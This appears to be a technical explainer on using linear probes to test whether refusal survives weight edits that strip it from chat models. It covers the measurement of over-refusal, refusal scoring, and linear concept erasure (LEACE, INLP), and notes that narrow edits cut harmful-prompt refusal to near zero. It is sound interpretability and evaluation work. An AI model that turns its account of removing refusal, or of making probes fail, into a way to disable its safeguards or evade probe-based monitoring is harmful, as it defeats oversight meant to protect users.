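# Using linear probes to measure whether refusal persists after a weight edit

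## What is measured, and how a before-and-after comparison is run

Refusal is when a language model declines a request. Developers train chat models to do this after pretraining, mainly so that they decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The two kinds can be worded alike. In XSTest, a public prompt set by Röttger and colleagues, a model should answer "How can I kill a Python process?" but decline "How can I kill a person?". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals into those on safety or policy grounds, those for lack of a capability, those where the request is too vague to answer, and over-refusals, where nothing was wrong with the request. Work on edited models mostly concerns harmful requests.

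Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token. Every layer works out two updates, one that draws on the text so far (attention) and one from a small feed-forward network (the MLP), and adds both to the vector:

h_l = h_(l−1) + Attn_l + MLP_l

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its value at one layer and token position for a given prompt is an activation, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B. The model computes its next word from the final layer's activation at the last token position, so whatever makes it begin a reply with "I can't" must affect that activation.

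A weight edit is any lasting change to a trained model's parameters, such as a narrow change along one direction, fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or unlearning (training meant to remove some knowledge or behaviour). Refusal depends heavily on a small number of directions in the residual stream, and an edit can remove nearly all of it. Across the six chat models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), refusal of harmful prompts fell from above 90% to 6% or less. This drop could mean that the edit destroyed the internal state that used to lead to refusal, or that it left that state in place and cut its connection to the output.

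The usual tool for looking inside a model is a linear probe, a classifier that takes an activation h, computes a score w·h + b, and predicts a label (say, "harmful") when the score is high. It needs a few hundred labelled prompts and almost no computing power. In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors. Other groups soon applied it to whole sentences, translation systems and image models. The survey is also commonly cited for the method's main weakness. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, so an accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

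### Recognition, decision, behaviour

People often conflate three questions when they ask whether refusal "persists": whether the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, whether it still represents, before it starts writing, that it is about to refuse, and whether it actually refuses.

Recognition, decision and behaviour are measured separately. To measure recognition, one trains a probe on prompts labelled "harmful" or "harmless". *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) defines harmfulness recognition this way, as the ability of a linear probe to separate the two kinds of prompt, and uses a different score to track how far a layer's update pushes the model towards refusing. This is a modest sense of "recognise", since it only describes where the activations lie. To measure the decision, one trains a probe on the labels "refused" and "answered". To measure behaviour, one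 reads the model's responses and counts the refusals.

In a well-behaved chat model, the harm and refusal labels are nearly the same. Suppose the model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 harmless ones, which is about what Lee and colleagues measured on their unedited models. The two labels then agree on 190 of the 200 prompts. A probe trained on either label will look much like a probe trained on the other, so a "refusal probe" may actually be detecting harm.

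To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, researchers need prompts on which the two labels disagree. Joad and colleagues sort prompts into four pools (harmful and refused, harmful and answered, benign and refused, benign and answered) and build a test set with 50 from each. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) makes the same distinction by changing the label while keeping the activations. One of its probes separates harmless prompts that the model refused from harmless prompts that it answered, so actual harm cannot explain the result. Another separates wrongly refused harmless prompts from rightly refused harmful ones, which rules out refusal as the explanation.

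Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains that a low refusal rate can therefore have two causes. If the representation of harm is damaged, the model needs more or better safety data. If that representation is intact and only its later use is broken, the repair belongs further downstream. Refusal rates cannot distinguish these cases. The paper's attempt to do so with a transferred probe did not work, and the paper lists this among the defects of its instruments rather than among its findings.

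### Running the probe

The harmful and harmless prompts should be hard to tell apart by their words alone. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier given only the words separates AdvBench's harmful instructions from Alpaca's everyday ones with an AUROC of 0.992, so a probe can hardly improve on it. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They instead took both classes from a single source, PKU-SafeRLHF, using 200 prompts whose recorded responses human or automatic labelling had flagged as seriously unsafe and 200 whose responses were all safe. On those prompts, a words-only classifier scores 0.834 to 0.846. XSTest matches the wording of the two classes more closely still, because its 200 unsafe prompts were written as contrasts to its 250 safe ones, with the same alarming words in both.

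Harm labels come with the dataset, so researchers can use them without running a model. XSTest's labels, for example, mark which prompts a well-calibrated model should refuse. Refusal labels are made by running a particular model and scoring its responses, so they include any errors the scorer makes. They also apply only to that model. The same prompt may get the opposite refusal label after an edit, so a paper that trains a "refusal probe" on an edited model needs to specify which model's refusals it used.

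**Token position.** Chat software wraps each request in a fixed template, so the last few tokens before the reply come from the template, not the user. Lee and colleagues take the activation at the last token. Joad and colleagues, in their feature analysis, take the token just before the reply, which they treat as the point where the model's response is determined. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages the last eight tokens of the bare prompt, with no template. I think any of these choices can be defended, but a before-and-after comparison needs the same input for both models, because otherwise a change in the activations may come from the text. Tsatsos dropped the template for this reason. Lee and colleagues kept it and fed the same template and tokens even to models that had never been trained to chat.

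**Layer.** A model has dozens of layers, and a probe usually reads one. Lee and colleagues fix four depths in advance, at 30, 45, 60 and 75% of the way up, which are layers 9, 14, 19 and 24 in a 32-layer model. Tsatsos tries every layer but chooses one using only the training prompts. On the Llama model, his choice ranged from layer 12 to layer 23, depending on which prompts he had set aside. Choosing the layer with the best test score inflates the reported result, even if no layer contains a signal.

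**Train and test split.** A random split puts close relatives of the same prompt on both sides, and the probe then gets credit for remembering a topic. Tsatsos merges XSTest's 18 prompt types into 8 groups, each holding a kind of safe prompt with its unsafe contrast, trains on seven groups and tests on the eighth, and rotates. (There is a price. Any two of the eight rounds share six of their seven training groups, so the error bars come out too narrow, as he says himself.)

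A probe's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how the training and test data are split. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained harm probes on one harmful and one benign dataset and tested them on a random fifth of the same data. Accuracy was above 98% in every case. But when they tested the probes on HarmBench, a harmful dataset not used in training, the probes flagged between 0 and 30.5% of it.

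That collapse is real, but its cause is less clear. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a probe's accuracy on it is the share of prompts that score above a fixed cut-off. Tsatsos set a cut-off that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in a second benchmark, OR-Bench. The same probes still ranked toxic prompts above benign ones there, with an AUROC of 0.669 to 0.840. Some of the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw may therefore come from a misplaced cut-off, as well as from the probes' failure to learn some of the relevant information.

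Most studies fit the probe with logistic regression, which turns the score s = w·h + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and searches for the w and b that make the training labels most probable, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. A few coordinates of the residual stream have enormous values, so it helps to rescale every coordinate to the same spread first. The alternative, a difference in means, subtracts the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scores each prompt by how far it lies along the resulting direction. This requires no search and very little data (Joad and colleagues use 32 prompts per class). The two methods can disagree because logistic regression can give less weight to a direction in which both classes vary a lot, while the difference in means doesn't adjust for that variation.

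After the edit, a researcher can train a new probe on the edited model's activations or apply the original probe to them. The first is called a **retrained** probe. The second is called a **carried-over**, frozen or transferred probe, and it keeps w, b and any rescaling exactly as they were on the original model. A retrained probe finds the label even if the edit has moved it, while a carried-over probe checks whether the label is still where it used to be. Tsatsos runs both and uses the retrained probe's performance as an upper limit on what any probe of that kind could achieve with the same data.

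| Measurement | Fitted on | Applied to | What a high score establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | Original model | Original model, unseen prompts | The label was linearly readable before the edit |
| Carried-over probe | Original model | Edited model | It is still readable along the old direction |
| Retrained probe | Edited model | Edited model, unseen prompts | It is readable along some direction |
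| Base-model control | Model before any safety training | The same model, unseen prompts | It was readable before the model learned to refuse |
| Text-only baseline | Words of the prompts | Words of unseen prompts | The prompts give the label away |

For the second row, it is worth checking in any paper whether the probe was fit and tested on the same prompts. In their main comparison, Lee and colleagues fit the probe on all 400 prompts and then apply it to the same 400 prompts as the edited model encodes them. This is a fair test of whether the old separation carried over, but it doesn't show whether the probe works on new prompts, which they tested separately on one model.

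Accuracy depends on where the cut-off lies, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, if a probe gives three harmful prompts scores of 2, 3 and 5 and three harmless ones scores of −4, −2 and −1, a cut-off at zero gives 100% accuracy, and AUROC is 1. If an edit then lowers every score by 6, the harmful prompts score −4, −3 and −1 and the harmless ones −10, −8 and −7. AUROC is still 1 because the order has not changed, but accuracy falls to 50% because the probe now classifies every prompt as harmless.

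In practice, weight edits can shift a probe's scores without changing their ranking, so a probe trained before the edit and reused after it can look perfect or useless depending on which metric a paper reports. AUROC is the better guide to what information remains. If the probe will be used as an alarm, accuracy at a cut-off fixed beforehand matters more, because the cut-off determines when the alarm goes off.

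### What to compare the score with

An AUROC of 0.9 means little without a baseline. According to Belinkov, early probing studies compared a probe's score with the score for always guessing the most common label, or with that of a probe trained on a randomised version of the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a control on the probe itself. They worried that a probe might do well because it had learned the task on its own, using the model's vectors only to identify the word. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict these tags. A probe can only do this by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one.

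The result is a good reason to keep probes simple. A linear probe scored 97.2 on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The scores on real tags alone would not have shown this difference. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, though, since 71.2 is far above what guessing among 45 tags would give.

Control tasks do not carry over directly to refusal, because a prompt usually occurs only once. A word recurs across a corpus, so it has the same random tag in the training and test text. Belinkov remarks that control tasks suit word-level labels and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still gives selectivity as the standard check, with random labels on the inputs. But if each prompt gets its own random label, no probe of any size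 can predict the labels of unseen prompts, and the held-out AUROC should be near 0.5. If the shuffled-label probe scores 0.6, something has leaked, for example through duplicate prompts on both sides of the split or a layer chosen using the test set.

A better control for refusal probes shuffles labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for an analogous problem. Its probes predict which internal states, taken from various points in a chain of reasoning, will lead to a recovered answer. States from early in the chain recover more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. The real probe's AUROC exceeds the control's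 by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

The control in that paper also works for refusal if topic replaces position. A chat model may refuse nearly everything about weapons and hardly anything about medicine. If a refusal probe does no better than one trained on labels shuffled within each topic, it has learned which topics the model refuses, and it would score just as well on an edited model that still represents those topics but no longer refuses.

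The text-only baseline is easier to run, and I would be slow to trust a study without one. Most such baselines train a classifier on word counts or short runs of characters, using the same split as the probe. On XSTest, Tsatsos's best text classifier scored 0.728, against 0.878 to 0.931 for probes on four models. On OR-Bench the margin shrank, to as little as 0.03 on the Llama model. Wang and colleagues found that a simple word-count classifier had an accuracy of 0.84 to 1.00 on the datasets where their probes scored above 0.98. In a before-and-after comparison, the baseline is the same for both models because the edit doesn't change the prompts. If a probe on the edited model scores no higher than this baseline, the model may have kept nothing except a record of the words it was given.

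The base model from which a chat model is made has had no safety training, and its probe score sets a second and usually higher floor. Lee and colleagues trained probes on three base models and the chat models made from them, using identical prompts and tokens. The AUROCs were 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* also finds that harmfulness can be decoded from base checkpoints. So a harm probe that reaches 0.93 on an edited model is detecting information that was present before the model was trained to refuse, which is easily mistaken for a remnant of refusal if the base model isn't tested too.

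### Scoring the answers

Measuring refusal behaviour can go wrong in at least as many ways as probing, though papers often give it a single sentence. A refusal rate is the share of prompts in a stated set that the model declines under a stated scoring rule, and changing the rule changes the rate. *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses a panel of three language models as judges, counts direct refusals, indirect refusals and non-responsive answers in its main experiment. In a follow-up experiment, two of the three judges were no longer available, the replacement panel failed more often on some models' answers than on others', and *RefusalBench* dropped non-responsive answers from the count. The paper discloses these changes, but they mean that the two sets of rates measure different quantities.

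The oldest method is phrase matching. Lee and colleagues search the first 400 characters of each answer for a fixed list of openings ("I cannot", "I won't", "I apologize", "as an AI" and their variants). The method is transparent and anyone can reproduce it, but it finds only exact matches. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports that its pattern missed several refusals because the model used a curly apostrophe and the pattern contained a straight one. Such a mistake can hide every "I can't" a model produces, and it will look like an effect of the edit if the edited and original models differ in punctuation.

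Joad and colleagues had three people label the answers to all 450 XSTest prompts. On the 401 answers where all three agreed, properly done phrase matching agreed with their label 90.0% of the time, and WildGuard, a language model trained to classify refusals, did so 96.3% of the time. The people agreed with one another on 89.7 to 95.3% of answers, so there is little room to improve on WildGuard. On all 450 answers, with the majority label as the standard, WildGuard's agreement drops to 89.5%, mainly because of hard-to-classify answers that ask for clarification or disclaim an ability and then help a bit anyway.

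Keyword matching does better than this in some settings. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studied questions that have no answer, and an audit of 4,500 outputs found 4 that its keyword detector had wrongly counted as refusals. I would not give this result much weight, because the authors have since replaced the detector and keep the audit only as a record. It does suggest that keyword matching works well when refusals are formulaic, but a weight edit may change how formulaic they are.

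Many model judges measure something other than refusal. Llama Guard, which is widely used, classifies whether an exchange is safe. A helpful answer to a harmless question and a needless refusal of it are both safe, so a safety judge is a poor measure of over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) scored a family of Gemma models with both Llama Guard and phrase matching, and found that Llama Guard usually reported less over-refusal. The base model was an exception, at 0.4% by phrase matching and 3.2% by Llama Guard, probably because a model without chat training does not use the stock refusal phrases.

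Judges can also fail by refusing to judge harmful text, since they are language models themselves. *JudgeSense* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes: a verdict, a refusal by the judge, and an output that the software cannot parse. Counting a judge's refusal as a verdict of either kind would distort the result, and dropping refusals without reporting it means that different models are scored on different prompts. The paper therefore repeats every comparison on the prompts that no judge refused.

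Lee and colleagues provide the best measure of how much two reasonable scorers can disagree. They collected 91,090 answers to harmful prompts, each scored by both phrase matching and Llama Guard. The two disagreed on 9,653 answers, or 10.6%. In 8,917 of those, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard classified it as safe, and in the other 736, the answer contained a refusal phrase but Llama Guard classified it as unsafe.

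The 10.6% average is a problem because the rate varies between groups of edited models. In one group, 131 of 1,800 answers were safe but contained no refusal phrase, compared with 535 of 1,800 in another group with a different edit. These were mostly fluent replies, with a median length of 55 words, and two thirds of them contained a legal or ethical warning. Asked to help with online bullying, one model repeated the request as a question, said no, and recommended kindness. Phrase matching scores that as compliance. So an edit can change how a model declines, and a study that relies on phrases alone will report that refusal has gone. Treating every answer that is not unsafe as a refusal makes the opposite mistake, since it counts evasions and rambling as refusals. Lee and colleagues report the two numbers separately and never compute one from the other, which seems right.

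An edited model may ramble because edits can damage a model in general. A broken model that repeats "sorry" in a loop has not refused anything, so refusals are commonly checked for perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Lee and colleagues count a refusal only if the original model gives it a perplexity below 50. Loops pass this test because they are highly predictable, so Lee and colleagues also compute a stricter measure that requires most three-word sequences in the answer to be distinct. Of 28,417 refusals that passed the first test, 1,273 were degenerate, and nine tenths of those came from a single control condition.

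The last item is a set of harmless prompts. It is needed because a model that refuses everything scores 100% on harmful prompts, which is the point of the title *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. One of the repairs that Lee and colleagues tried on edited models brought refusal of harmful prompts back to 98%, but it also resulted in refusal of 66% of the harmless ones. After an edit that removes refusal, the harmless set also shows whether the model still answers ordinary questions sensibly and how often the scorer wrongly labels a response as a refusal.

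Scoring the unedited model first is also useful. Lee and colleagues had to drop Mistral-7B-Instruct from their study because it refused only 16 to 18% of AdvBench prompts before any edit, which left very little refusal to remove.

### When almost no refusals are left

Successful edits push the refusal rate close to zero, where small samples mislead. Suppose an edited model answers all 100 prompts in a test. The measured rate is 0%. The textbook formula for a confidence interval uses the measured rate to estimate its own uncertainty and returns an interval of zero width, which is absurd. The Wilson interval behaves better. With no refusals in n prompts its upper end is

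z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

If a model refuses none of 100 harmful prompts, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%. A model that refuses one harmful request in 27 could therefore produce the same result. The upper end is 7.1% with 50 prompts and 8.8% with 40, and it falls below 1% only after 381 prompts without a refusal. Running the same 100 prompts again does not help if the model always picks its most probable next word, as models in these tests commonly do, because each prompt then gets the same answer every time.

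Four refusals in 100 give a confidence interval of 1.6 to 9.8%, which overlaps with the interval for zero refusals. Two edited models with scores of 0 and 4 may well refuse equally often, so a ranking of editing methods based on differences that small is mostly noise.

The effect on probes is worse. Suppose a researcher trains a refusal probe on the model that refused 4 of 100 prompts. A classifier that always predicts "complies" is 96% accurate. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives every prompt the same score, so reporting AUROC shows that it can't distinguish refusals from compliance. But AUROC doesn't make up for having only four refusals. Each one determines a quarter of the AUROC, so if one drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom, AUROC falls by 0.25. If the prompts are split into five parts for cross-validation, at least one part contains no refusals, and AUROC is undefined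 there.

More prompts would help unless the model never refuses. At a 4% refusal rate, it takes about 800 harmful prompts to collect the 32 refusals that Joad and colleagues use to estimate a single average, and 5,000 to collect the 200 per class that Lee and colleagues use for their harm probe.

This makes the decision to refuse hardest to measure directly in the models where people most want to know about it, which is why so many studies of edited models report a harm probe. Harm labels come with the dataset and stay balanced however the model behaves, so a probe can always be retrained on them. Researchers could instead label each prompt by whether the original model refused it. This keeps the classes usable, but the resulting probe predicts the original model's decisions, not the edited model's. In the example above, those decisions match the harm labels on about 95% of prompts, so it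 is hard to tell whether a high score reflects the decisions or recognition of harm.

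## What the mathematics of linear probes settles in advance

Researchers can retrain a harm probe after any weight edit, but sometimes the edit alone determines the probe's score, so running the probe adds no information.

A linear probe gives each prompt the score s = w·h + b. In the simplest case, activations in the edited model no longer vary along w, so every prompt gets the same score and AUROC is 0.5 for any prompts and any label. This result is worth reporting because it confirms that the edit had its intended effect on the activations, but it gives no information about other directions. A probe whose weights lie only partly along w loses only that part of its score, and the rest can separate the prompts nearly as well as before.

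### An example with eleven coordinates

A toy model has activations with eleven coordinates. Harmless prompts average 0 on every coordinate. Harmful prompts average 2 on the first coordinate, x₁, and 1 on each of the other ten. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Half of the prompts are harmful. The model refuses whenever x₁ exceeds 1.

The model therefore refuses Φ(1) = 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A probe that reads only x₁, with its cut-off at 1, classifies 84% of prompts correctly. The best linear probe weights each coordinate by the difference between the class means on that coordinate. Its mean scores for the two classes are √(2² + 10 × 1²) = √14, or 3.74, standard deviations apart, so with the cut-off midway between them it classifies Φ(3.74/2)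 = 97% of prompts correctly.

Suppose an edit holds x₁ at 0 for every prompt. The model then refuses nothing, and the probe on x₁ necessarily drops to 50% accuracy. The other ten coordinates still separate the classes by √10 = 3.16 standard deviations, so the best linear probe classifies 94% of prompts correctly.

The original eleven-coordinate probe, with its weights and cut-off unchanged, classifies 91% of prompts correctly. It ranks prompts as well as the retrained probe does, but harmful prompts now score lower, and 17% of them fall below the cut-off, compared with 3% before the edit.

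A different edit to the same original model shifts every prompt along the direction of the line joining the two class averages, so that its position in that direction matches the line's midpoint. The edit changes nothing at right angles to the line. Harmful and harmless prompts then have the same average on all eleven coordinates, and no linear probe beats guessing. But the model still refuses half of the prompts in each class, because x₁ now averages 1 in both classes, which is exactly the refusal threshold. Its overall refusal rate is the same as before the edit.

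| | Original model | x₁ held at 0 | Class averages equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful prompts | 84% | 0% | 50% |
| Refusal of harmless prompts | 16% | 0% | 50% |
| Accuracy of probe on x₁ | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of best linear probe | 97% | 94% | 50% |
| AUROC of best linear probe | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.5 |

The contrast is large because there are ten extra coordinates. With only one, the best probe after holding x₁ at 0 would be right 69% of the time, and with four it would be right 84% of the time. But real activations have thousands of coordinates, and harmful requests differ from harmless ones in topic, tone and vocabulary as well as in harm, so a narrow edit is unlikely to remove every difference.

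### Present and used

The ten extra coordinates carry information about harm that the toy model's refusal rule does not use, either before or after the edit. A probe can still succeed on these coordinates, so even a perfect score would not show that the model uses the information.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), a paper on removing a chosen concept from activations, says that a model uses a concept only if its outputs carry information about that concept. Its hidden states must then carry that information too, by the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that no computation on a variable can add information the variable lacked about something else. If a model's hidden states carry no information about harm, it cannot treat harmful and harmless prompts differently, though it can still refuse without distinguishing between them, as the last column of the table shows.

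This argument depends on two conditions. First, "hidden states" must mean everything that the rest of the computation can read. One layer at one token position is not enough, because later layers also read other positions. Second, no information can remain in any form, whereas a linear probe at chance rules out only information that a linear probe can find.

### The condition for linear erasure

Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear probe must fail exactly when all classes have the same average activation. Failing means that, under every loss that is nonnegative and convex in the prediction, no linear predictor Wh + b of the label from the activation h has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. Such losses include cross-entropy (the loss in logistic regression) and squared error. The paper calls this condition linear guardedness. Equivalently, no coordinate of the activation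 has any covariance with the label.

One half of the proof is short. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction at the average activation. If every class has the same average activation, the average prediction is also the same for every class, and a constant predictor that always outputs it has a loss no higher than the linear predictor's.

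For the other half, start logistic regression with all weights at zero and an intercept that matches the share p of harmful prompts. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts. If these differ at all, a small step towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so the constant was not the best predictor.

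An edit that removes the exact difference in means at one site therefore meets the condition there. Belrose and colleagues note that Mean Projection, an earlier method that deletes only this direction, already guaranteed this. Their own method, LEACE, equalises the class averages with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. It rescales the data so that every direction has equal spread, projects, and then undoes the rescaling.

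If a study equalises the classes' average activations on a set of prompts and then trains a linear probe on those same activations, the probe will fail regardless of the model. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical-image embeddings, makes this point about a common audit in which the data owner checks that a probe has fallen to chance. On the data used to fit the eraser, an optimally fitted logistic probe outputs a constant and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction.

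With 400 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can almost always fit its training prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random, because there are more coordinates than prompts. If a single direction, the difference between the class means, is then removed, the best-fitting probe on those prompts is a constant, so neither the perfect fit nor the later failure is much evidence about the model.

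The theorem does not cover raw accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose nine in ten harmful prompts score +1 along some direction and the rest score −9, while nine in ten harmless prompts score −1 and the rest score +9. The few extreme scores cancel the others, so both classes average 0 and logistic regression gives this direction no weight. But a cut-off at zero would classify 90% of prompts correctly, and the scores have an AUROC of 0.81.

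Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, warn of a related gap: a loss near chance does not by itself imply low accuracy. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 51% every time has an average loss of 0.673, barely below the 0.693 of a coin flip, and it never makes a mistake. (A probe that was free to enlarge its weights would soon push the 51% towards 100%, so this mostly concerns probes with a heavy penalty on the weights.)

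### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee holds only for one label, at one layer and token position, on one distribution of prompts. For example, equalising the average activations of refused and answered prompts does not equalise those of harmful and harmless prompts unless the two labels match on every prompt.

**Other layers and positions.** Equalising the class averages at one layer and position doesn't guarantee that they are equal elsewhere. If an edit equalises them at layer 14 for the last token only, attention in layer 15 can copy the difference back from earlier tokens, where the averages still differ. The MLP can also create a difference where there was none. Suppose that, along some direction, half the harmful prompts lie at −3 and half at +3, while all the harmless ones lie at 0. Both classes average 0, but a unit that outputs only the positive part of its input averages 1.5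 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. Belrose and colleagues note that changing one layer shifts the activations at all later layers, so erasers fitted separately to each layer of the original model may fail when applied together. They instead fit each layer's eraser on activations computed with the earlier layers' erasers already applied.

**New prompts.** Sample averages differ from population averages, so an erasure fitted on one set of prompts leaves some difference between the classes on new ones. He and colleagues show that the squared size of this difference, after rescaling, grows with d/n, the ratio of coordinates to fitting examples. Work on refusal often has fewer prompts than coordinates, so a held-out probe can easily score above chance after a correctly executed erasure. Switching to another dataset is a larger change, since two benchmarks may differ in which topics and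 phrasings separate their harmful prompts from their harmless ones.

A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can easily separate the prompts at −3 and +3 from those at 0. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing this in general requires either damaging the activations or knowing in detail how the data were generated.

The model's own output step is also nonlinear. A language model multiplies its final activation by one weight vector per vocabulary item and, in the simplest case, picks the item with the highest score. Ravfogel and colleagues show that this step can recover a linearly erased concept, which earlier work had assumed was impossible because the scores are linear. Their counterexample has four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, with opposite quadrants sharing a label. The two classes have the same average and no linear probe can tell them apart,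 but a classifier with four outputs can identify the quadrant and therefore the label. They prove that such leakage is impossible with only two outputs under certain assumptions, but a chat model has tens of thousands of outputs.

### Why probing again finds more

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), the usual method of linear erasure before LEACE. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the label, then removes from every activation the component that the classifier uses. A new classifier trained on what remains often still beats chance, so INLP repeats the process until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

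In the eleven-coordinate example, one round would be enough because the best probe points exactly along the difference in means, μ₁ − μ₀. In general, for normally distributed classes that share a covariance matrix Σ, the best linear probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). It points along the difference in means only if μ₁ − μ₀ is an eigenvector of Σ.

Suppose two coordinates have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8 within each class, and the class means differ by 2 on the first coordinate and by 0 on the second. The best probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). It uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first, and it is right on 95% of prompts. Removing the probe's direction leaves a line on which the classes still differ, and a second probe is right on 68% of prompts. INLP then removes that line too, leaving nothing. Removing the difference in means instead would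 have reduced every linear probe to chance in one step and kept the second coordinate intact.

Sampling error has the same effect, because a probe fitted on a few hundred prompts never points exactly along the ideal direction. So if a new probe succeeds after a researcher removes the first probe's direction, the model has not necessarily stored a second copy of the concept. A new probe ordinarily succeeds even when the classes differ along a single line, as in the two-coordinate example.

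Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on vectors for 7,500 words each with a strong male association, a strong female association and no gender association. A linear classifier distinguished the two genders with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds of it. A network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0% after those rounds, so most of the information had survived in a form that INLP was not designed to remove.

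In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) ran one round of this procedure on 55 kinds of harm. For each kind, they trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attention outputs to separate ten harmful prompts from ten harmless Alpaca prompts. They then removed each probe's direction and trained another probe, which was again highly accurate. They suggest that each kind of harm may therefore occupy a nonlinear space, but the result can be explained without one. Ten prompts per class give only a rough estimate of any direction, and harmful prompts are so easy to tell from Alpaca's by wording alone that many separating directions should remain.

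*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared Mean Projection with the 35 rounds of INLP from the gender experiments. A single Mean Projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did and disturbed the other relations between words less.

### Probes use correlated features

INLP also relies on the probe to find the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that this can fail even under assumptions chosen to favour the probe. They assume that the concept has its own coordinates, that another task has separate ones, and that the concept's coordinates alone classify every example correctly. Using the other task's coordinates therefore cannot improve the probe's accuracy, but they prove that the probe will still use them if they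 line up with the concept on the examples nearest the boundary.

Training can select a probe that mixes harm with alarming wording even when harm alone classifies every prompt correctly. Suppose the first coordinate measures harm and the second measures alarming wording. Borderline prompts lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and clear cases lie at (3, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only harm classifies them all correctly, and the nearest prompts are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights harm and wording equally also classifies them all correctly, but every prompt is at a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41. Training that maximises the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest prompt, therefore selects the mixed probe. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution if it runs long enough on separable data.

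If a researcher removes the mixed direction to erase the harm information, the borderline prompts all land on the same point, but the clear cases stay as far apart as before along the remaining line, which blends harm and wording. The edit damages the wording information and leaves much of the harm information in place. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, INLP's first step corrupts the other task's features and later steps cannot undo this. Enough further steps may destroy everything in the representation.

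The proof assumes neatly separated features and a fixed representation, which real models do not guarantee. Kumar and colleagues therefore tested INLP on RoBERTa, an older language model, fine-tuned on three datasets. In one, the task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". They first trained task classifiers that did not use the concept, so a sound removal method should not have harmed them. On the contradiction task, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing at every nonzero correlation they tried between the concept and the task label, but not when the two were uncorrelated. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem, because in a synthetic test the partly processed classifier depended on the concept more than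 it had at the start.

In a well-behaved chat model, the labels for whether a prompt is harmful and whether the model refuses it agree on about 95% of prompts, so the two are very strongly correlated.

### What later methods repair

Mean Projection and LEACE remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. On part-of-speech labels in BERT, another older language model, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a probe still did better than always guessing the most common label, while LEACE removed only 17. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found a similar gap for grammatical relations, where INLP removed 779 directions and either alternative removed 41. The difference matters most when erasure is used to test what information a model relies on, because removing hundreds of directions harms the model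 whatever they encode. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses the same loss of dimensions by following the gradients of a nonlinear probe instead of projecting onto a linear probe's null space.

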